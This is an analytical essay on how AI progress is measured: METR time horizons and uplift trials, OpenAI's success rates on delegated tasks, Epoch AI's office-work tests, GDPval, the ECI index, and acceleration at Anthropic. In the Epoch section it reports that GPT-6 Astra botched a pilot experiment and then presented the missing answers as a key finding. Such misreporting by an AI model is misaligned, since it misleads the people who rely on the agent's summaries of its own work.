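This effect can be strong. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't change the other five. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the measured saving is only 8%.

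Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on one task hard to interpret. Three tasks that each take two hours by hand would take six hours in total. A developer who gives all three to agents at once and finishes them together after three hours has halved the time. But if the developer records three hours for each task, the trial shows a 50% slowdown.

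The bias makes 18% and 4% more like lower limits than best estimates, though METR cannot say how much higher the true figures are. The problem will probably get worse as the tools improve, because a trial that compares AI with no AI needs participants who are willing to work without it. Giving the comparison group an older model would attract more developers, but the trial would then measure the gain from a newer model instead of the gain from using AI at all. METR is changing the design and exploring other methods, such as analysing coding agents' transcripts automatically.

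### Work that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Records of what AI companies' own staff ask agents to do are another source of evidence. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

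The averages combine types of work with very different success rates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

OpenAI's earlier report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes how the company first made such estimates. OpenAI had an AI agent examine researchers' sessions and classify whether the agent they were using had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures use an updated method, so they are not comparable with the September ones.

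Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, because outcomes are clearest when a program runs or a test passes, and agents tend to be better at that kind of work. A researcher who asks for a list of promising experiments may not know for months whether the list was any good. The human times are estimates, and even experts' estimates were often far off in METR's task suite. If the classifier mistakenly put many easy tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, the 46% would be too high.

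Counting only unaided successes has the opposite effect, because it treats an agent that needed one hint the same as one that produced nothing usable. OpenAI found in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at over 70% of such tasks, with or without help, which is more than twice the unaided figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) misses this distinction when it says agents fail 75% of inference coding tasks. Some of those tasks will have ended in working code after a researcher stepped in.

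### How the choice of tasks moves the figure

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% does not measure model improvement alone. Success rates vary widely by type of work, so such a change could have a large effect. Suppose researchers delegate only two types of task, and agents succeed at 79% of one and 25% of the other throughout. If the easier type grows from 10% to 40% of tasks, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any change in the agents.

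Some of OpenAI's data suggest such a shift. Monitoring, at which agents succeed 79% of the time, was one of the categories in which the researchers' use of agents grew most between January and August. People also learn from experience which jobs agents do badly, and they stop giving agents those jobs.

OpenAI reports that its researchers also delegated increasingly long and high-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend outside the company, using data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Many of these requests may have failed, but they show users becoming more ambitious. Sorting tasks into time bands corrects for their greater length, but not for vaguer instructions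 or a greater need for judgement, both of which would lower the success rate within a band.

The two shifts have opposite effects, and nobody has measured which is larger. Better models probably still explain much of the rise. A change in the mix of tasks would have to be very large to double the success rate in one band and nearly triple it in the other, and benchmark scores rose quickly over the same months. OpenAI could settle the question by giving an older and a newer model the same sample of delegated tasks. It could also, more easily, recalculate both months' averages using the same share of each type of task.

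### Why researchers use agents that fail half the time

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. By October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers typically had at least four running at once at the day's peak. These figures measure activity, and spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model or a model uses more tokens for the same job.

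In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Changes in how researchers get help are more persuasive evidence. OpenAI says requests have fallen in one of the main channels where staff ask other teams for technical help, with no sign that the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came.

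Heavy use is consistent with a 46% success rate if researchers can quickly recognise the failures. Complaints in OpenAI's interviews suggest that this is not always possible. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and the amount of "AI slop" they had to deal with. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

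In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so agents that finish 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided can meet it, because they will also finish some tasks of several days, particularly when a person directs them.

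Anthropic instead estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share can grow because Claude succeeds more often or because staff give it more work, so the 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

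### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Outsiders can't inspect the tasks behind these company figures, but Epoch AI has tested agents on work from its own office and published examples of what went wrong. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the context they needed, use tools and meet the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. Each task had a rubric listing the points on which a manager would judge an employee's work.

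In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and each met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading the score as 65% of the way to automation, because the agents may have met mostly the easier items.

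The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. On another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information for a reader to take in.

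Of these two mistakes, the bad setting would do an employer more harm. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but a false finding caused by a bad setting looks real until someone rechecks the set-up, and a reader who trusted the agent's summary would have no reason to do that.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the strongest available, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

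Agents passed none of the tasks partly because of how Epoch AI chooses them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, agents will always fail most of the remaining tasks, even as they improve. The number of tasks removed, so far one, would be a better measure of progress. In an earlier attempt by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, AI failed every task.

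Requiring every item also makes the standard strict. Even some human patches failed METR's maintainer review. Suppose a rubric has ten items and an agent meets each one 65% of the time, independently. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65^10, or about 1%. If it met each item 85% of the time, that chance would be about 20%, and at 93% it would be about 50%. So even if agents improve steadily, the share of tasks they pass will stay low for a long time and may then rise quickly.

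### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both use work from a wide range of occupations, but they give very different impressions of the same models. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, from 23 fields, that clients had paid freelancers to complete. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. According to early results quoted in a reader's comment under the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

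OpenAI had released GDPval a month earlier. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. GPT-5 won or tied in about 39% of these comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in just under half. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index within a few weeks of each other. Part of the gap comes from the different kinds of work the two benchmarks test. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can write directly or produce with a short program. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include 3D models, animations and architectural drawings, which usually require specialised software and visual judgement. These projects also tend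 to be larger than GDPval tasks.

The scoring rules widen the gap. In a side-by-side comparison, a report only has to be at least as good as the other one, so it can win without being good enough to use. An acceptance test has a fixed standard, and one missing file can fail an otherwise good project. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the agents' failures on the freelance projects involved work below a professional standard, and another 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. The same effect appears within a single Epoch AI test, where the leading agents met 65% of the requirements but completed none of the tasks acceptably.

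The first Remote Labor Index results are now a baseline. They come from the generation of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was between two and four hours, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. A GDPval score above 50% means that professionals usually liked the model's file at least as much as the expert's. But a company that wants to replace the expert also needs to know how bad the remaining files are, since one disastrous contract can cost more than many slightly better ones save.

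Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as benchmarks such as GDPval do, because AI's effects are uneven and the best models already cost more than they are worth for many tasks. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect strong models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November but did badly at software engineering. Their selection makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but it leaves out too much of the economy to measure how much of the economy's work AI can do.

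### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

If agents finish only half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, a time horizon of a working week looks much too long. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) quantifies this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares OpenAI's internal data and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with three estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete 80% of the time.

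Two of the estimates start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single capability scale using item-response theory. METR has not measured a horizon for every recent model, so forecasters use a model's ECI score to estimate its horizon. The other estimate comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that forecasts very rapid progress.

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
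|---|---|---|
| From ECI, for the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| From the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From ECI, for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last estimate is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 and by 177 gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, so the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to researchers' preference for tasks that a program can grade, which leave out the messiness of real work.

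The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest of the six because they compare estimates for the same model. Choosing the best model on the index instead makes the gap about four times as large.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Taking about 2.8 hours as the middle of the two-to-four-hour band and 5.7 hours as the middle of the next, one can draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month:

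| Month in 2026 | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The October value of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison, but it depends on extending the curve far below the shortest band, where the curve's shape is least certain. The 50% horizon for October is more reliable because it needs much less extrapolation.

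### Replies to Naam

Critics object that ECI may be a poor way to estimate a time horizon. Converting an ECI score into hours requires another formula, which adds error. METR's direct measurements suggest that the estimate of 26.7 hours is too long. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February. If the frontier has since doubled every 3.6 months, it reached a little under four hours by September, about a seventh of 26.7. That is still about 19 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI. The 50% horizons, a working week of about 40 hours and 2 hours 13 minutes, differ by a factor of about 18. Accepting the objection therefore removes the largest ratios in Naam's comparison but leaves a gap of nearly 20-fold.

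Another reply is that some of the delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data do not support, or for a repair that needs access the agent lacks. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them, but a company's records include them. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Correcting OpenAI's October figures for that share raises the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34. Correcting for a 30% share raises it to 78 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain all of it.

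Impossible tasks could also explain why the 80% horizon appears to have hardly grown. If 15% of tasks were impossible in both months, the horizon doubled from 17 to 34 minutes between March and October, instead of rising by about a quarter.

Anthropic's data are missing from the comparison, and some critics suggest that its models are far ahead. Naam responds that Anthropic should publish the data. He notes that METR had to redact the most compelling evidence from its assessment of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. To close the gap, Anthropic's models would need a 20-fold longer horizon, which is a lead of about 16 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. Public models show no lead close to that size. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top place on ECI, according to Epoch AI, and Fable 5.1 and Astra tied on Epoch AI's office tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI may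 both have stronger unreleased models.

A difference in how the two organisations define human time may matter more than any of these points. METR times people who are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's estimate of two to four hours may be for a researcher who already knows the code, the data and the purpose of the experiment. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a three-hour task there would count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, and most of the gap would disappear. Nobody has measured the ratio for OpenAI's tasks, and the classifier's estimates may not be based on an insider's time.

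Naam's warning about using the horizons still holds despite these replies. A manager who sees "a working week" on METR's chart and gives an agent a week of an experienced employee's work will usually be disappointed. In October, OpenAI's agents had an even chance of finishing a job unaided if it takes a person a little over two hours, and about a one-in-three chance if it takes most of a day. An experienced employee relies on knowledge of the project that the agent has to get from a prompt and a set of files.

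His claim that real-world progress is far slower than the forecasts is much less secure because it relies on the 80% horizon, which impossible tasks and the shape of the curve can easily distort. In the same OpenAI data, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in press accounts of METR's latest suite, but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR first reported in 2025. Changes in what researchers delegated could have raised or lowered this figure.

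## Whether progress is speeding up

On METR's latest task suite, the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the first study, but METR changed the tasks in between. To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers need one measure that covers many years and many kinds of task. A single benchmark can't cover enough years, because models usually saturate a benchmark within three.

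### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The model's expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

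where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means that the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, so scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out release dates and training compute (the computation used to train a model), so the method does not force newer models to rank higher.

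Take Llama 2-70B, a Meta model from July 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025. In a table of scores on three mathematics benchmarks from Epoch AI, these two models have no test in common. Llama 2-70B took GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GPT-5 took a mock version of the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad. GPT-4o mini took both and so connects them:

| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | ECI |
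|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | 117 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 126 |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 150 |

Rearranging the equation gives the log-odds of a score as α_b × (C_m − D_b). Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's on the same test removes the difficulty D_b and leaves the slope α_b times the gap in capability. On GSM8K, the log-odds are 0.85 for Llama 2-70B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini. Dividing the difference of 1.47 by a slope of 0.16 per point gives a gap of 9 points. On the mock AIME, the log-odds are −2.59 for GPT-4o mini and 1.90 for GPT-5, and a slope of 0.19 makes this a gap of 24 points. Adding the two gaps puts GPT-5 33 points above Llama 2-70B. The two slopes here are values that fit these three models, while the real calculation estimates each slope from every model that took the test.

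A comparison that relies on one connecting model is fragile. If GPT-4o mini had scored 4% on the mock AIME instead of 7%, the total gap would be 3 points wider, because the curve is almost flat near 0%, where a small change in score means a large change in capability. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, which gives most pairs of models many connections.

### What a point on the scale means

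The scale has no natural zero, because adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. It has no natural unit either. Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable.

In theory, a 10-point rise on Epoch AI's index is the same improvement whether it starts from 100 or 140. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.19, any five-point rise multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.6, which would raise a benchmark score of 50% to 72%. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point rise also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

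A single score doesn't show how a model's ability varies between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI therefore also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well on other tests.

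Flaws in the benchmarks also affect the index, and developers can raise a model's score by training for particular tests. Scores change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data and refits the whole set. One of its tables lists o3 at 144 and another at 147. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the calculation with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

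### The faster pace since 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A similar analysis of METR's time horizon found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and if the early pace was really faster than 8 points a year, the acceleration was smaller.

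Epoch AI links the change to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 models, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Either the date of the break is imprecise or something else had already started to speed up progress.

To find the break, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier scores, used a program to choose where they met, and compared the slopes. They first tested the method on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the test never misses a real acceleration, a positive result should raise their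 estimate to only about 40%.

The evidence that progress sped up in 2024 goes beyond one positive test, because the faster pace continued and the time horizon shows a similar change. However, the time horizon and the measure used in that test are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade.

Connected lines also can't distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year. If one unusually good model adds an extra 7.5 points, later models will stay 7.5 points above the old line. If the pace doubles instead, models will also be 7.5 points above the old line after six months, but 15 points above it after a year. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro was almost 7 points wide, so telling a jump from a faster pace would take several more months of new models.

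### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest claim of a further acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

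METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. The earlier period begins almost exactly when Epoch AI found the previous acceleration, so METR is comparing the past year with a period when progress was already fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with public ones. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

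When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR had the right to say when Anthropic redacted something important, and it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore check the AECI analysis but not the rest of the case. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

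The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less confidence, and that METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this early warning threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

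### A jump with Mythos, a steeper line, or both

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models and scored much higher when they appeared in spring 2026. METR's data include unreleased models that continue the faster rise, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos caused a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

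dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, had Claude redraw METR's AECI chart to test a combination of the two explanations. A jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the pace is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

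Both 1.63 and 1.69 lie inside METR's interval, so the disagreement is mainly about what caused the acceleration. A jump could come from training a bigger model, which any company can do once by spending more. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against this explanation. But dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the normal trend for compute while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it. In that case, part of the rise at Mythos was a return to the trend.

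dprkay's trend line for the Opus models, fitted without Mythos, rises by about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year for Mythos. If both continued, the smaller Opus models would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one of the trends can't last. The Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can now train them on Mythos's output, which would raise their scores quickly, but only for a while.

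### Evidence from other companies

Public scores show a smaller acceleration than Anthropic's internal ones. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 a year later. If refitting has not shifted the scale much, the frontier rose 20 points that year, about 1.3 times the earlier pace of 15 points a year. This is close to METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers. Epoch AI also notes that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

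The time horizon shows little sign that the pace of progress has doubled again. If five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a gain of 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months, and 29 points a year implies one about every two months. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is much closer to four months than to two. However, the five-point rule dates from the index's launch and may no longer hold.

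OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks implied that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. Seven months of data are enough to estimate a rough pace, but too few to tell whether it has changed. The success rates also measure something different from AECI, which covers only well-specified tests.

### How much AI would have to help

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is much less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part.

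Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through growth in training compute and through better methods. Suppose that compute contributes 40% of the normal pace and better methods contribute 60%. If compute keeps growing as before, the pace doubles only when

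0.4 + 0.6 × s = 2,

where s is the speed-up in finding better methods. This gives s = 2.7. Finding methods also takes computing for experiments, which AI does not increase. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work about 2.7², or 7, times as fast. Cotra's range is 4 to 9. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, which raises the estimate to around 10 after several months of faster progress.

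Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, which agrees with Cotra's estimate. Such reports may be unreliable, since programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast, and gave a rough guess of only about 1.55-fold for the actual labour speed-up.

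A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the published records of what agents do. A researcher who hands over half the work completely is at most twice as fast. To be ten times as fast, a researcher has to cut the total time to a tenth, including time spent on the parts that agents do badly. This could happen if Anthropic's internal models are much better than public ones, or if researchers use agents to run many experiments that they would never have tried by hand. Otherwise, AI probably explains less than 80% of the acceleration, or the acceleration is smaller than twofold. METR's evidence on this question is redacted.

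### The falling price of a fixed score

Another way to measure the pace of progress is to track the price of a fixed level of performance. In its September 2026 report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimates that this price falls about 13-fold a year on average. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than that. It dropped 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

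Prices can fall even if the best models stop improving, because developers can still make cheaper models that match them. Competition can also lower prices by reducing profit margins, without any technical progress. And a 13-fold fall per year is a rate, so it can't show whether prices are falling faster than before.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability also fell, by about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on how much a model improves with extra compute, which they could measure only in three families of Llama models. Their estimates of the annual fall range from zero to 50-fold.

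### How well the trend has predicted

According to Ho and colleagues, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend in the ECI frontier in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models arrived just then.

Cotra's forecasts of METR's time horizon are a more direct test of the trend. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Two doublings a year would have raised it to a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. By 5 March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra revised the December forecast to more than 100 hours.

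The published time horizon so far is about a working week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. This is 0.7 doublings above the January median and at least 1.3 below the March revision. But Astra dates from September, and if newer models have kept up a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon will be roughly 80 hours at the end of December and the March forecast will have been closer. The change of suite also prevents an exact score for either forecast.

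Simply extending METR's own trends from Opus 4.6 gives these predictions for September, seven months later:

| Trend used | Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 25 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 63 hours |

The middle trend comes closest to 40 hours, but the uncertain starting point makes this weaker evidence for that trend. The interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough for any of the three trends to be right.

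Forecasts of AI's effect on research have been less accurate, if METR's assessment is correct. In forecasts that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. After METR's report, all of these forecasters predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz notes that another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

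A surprise this large could mean that the forecasting models were wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their dates, the new dates are not independent evidence of acceleration.

### What could bend the curve

Progress could speed up further if better models make researchers faster and those researchers build better models sooner. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. To speed up progress, this feedback must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cotra calculates that help from AI must keep increasing just to hold the pace at its new level.

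Some recent sources of growth can't continue for long. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too large to double again. Companies can also run out of money for agents. At OpenAI, daily use by researchers at the 90th percentile, valued at customer prices, tripled from about $7,500 in mid-August to $23,000 by October. Falling prices help, since a 13-fold fall each year lets a fixed budget buy twice as much about every three months, but use at OpenAI was growing faster.

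A company might also decide to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

Measurement problems can make progress appear to speed up or slow down when its pace hasn't changed. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its newest models harder to detect. Few models have done well on newer, harder benchmarks, and the index tends to overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks at first. A model that scores well on one may therefore be rated too high until Epoch AI has enough results to correct the rating.

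## From task results to claims about autonomy

The 50% time horizon of the best public models is about 40 hours, according to press accounts of TH2. Faisal's headline for this was "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", which could easily lead to the claim that a model can do a week of an employee's work alone. Even if the 40-hour figure were exactly right, that claim would need five more premises. METR's tasks must resemble the job. Someone must be able to tell, without METR's grader, whether the work succeeded. The model must choose sensible next steps. Its errors must do little harm, or someone must notice them. And a week of work must behave like one long task.

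### Whether the tasks resemble the job

The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that METR's tasks, like those of most AI benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this design is too weak for a chart that so many people treat as the leading indicator of AI capability.

The messiness ratings in METR's 2025 paper support this criticism. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They found that success rose at a similar pace whatever the messiness, but they were comparing tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones, which leaves out the range where most research and management would fall.

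In July 2025, METR also compared time horizons across nine benchmarks from other fields. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to three hours. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about 0.6 times a year. A job that involves both writing code and operating software through a screen therefore includes tasks with very different horizons. METR had no data on vaguely specified tasks or ones that need a lot of background knowledge.

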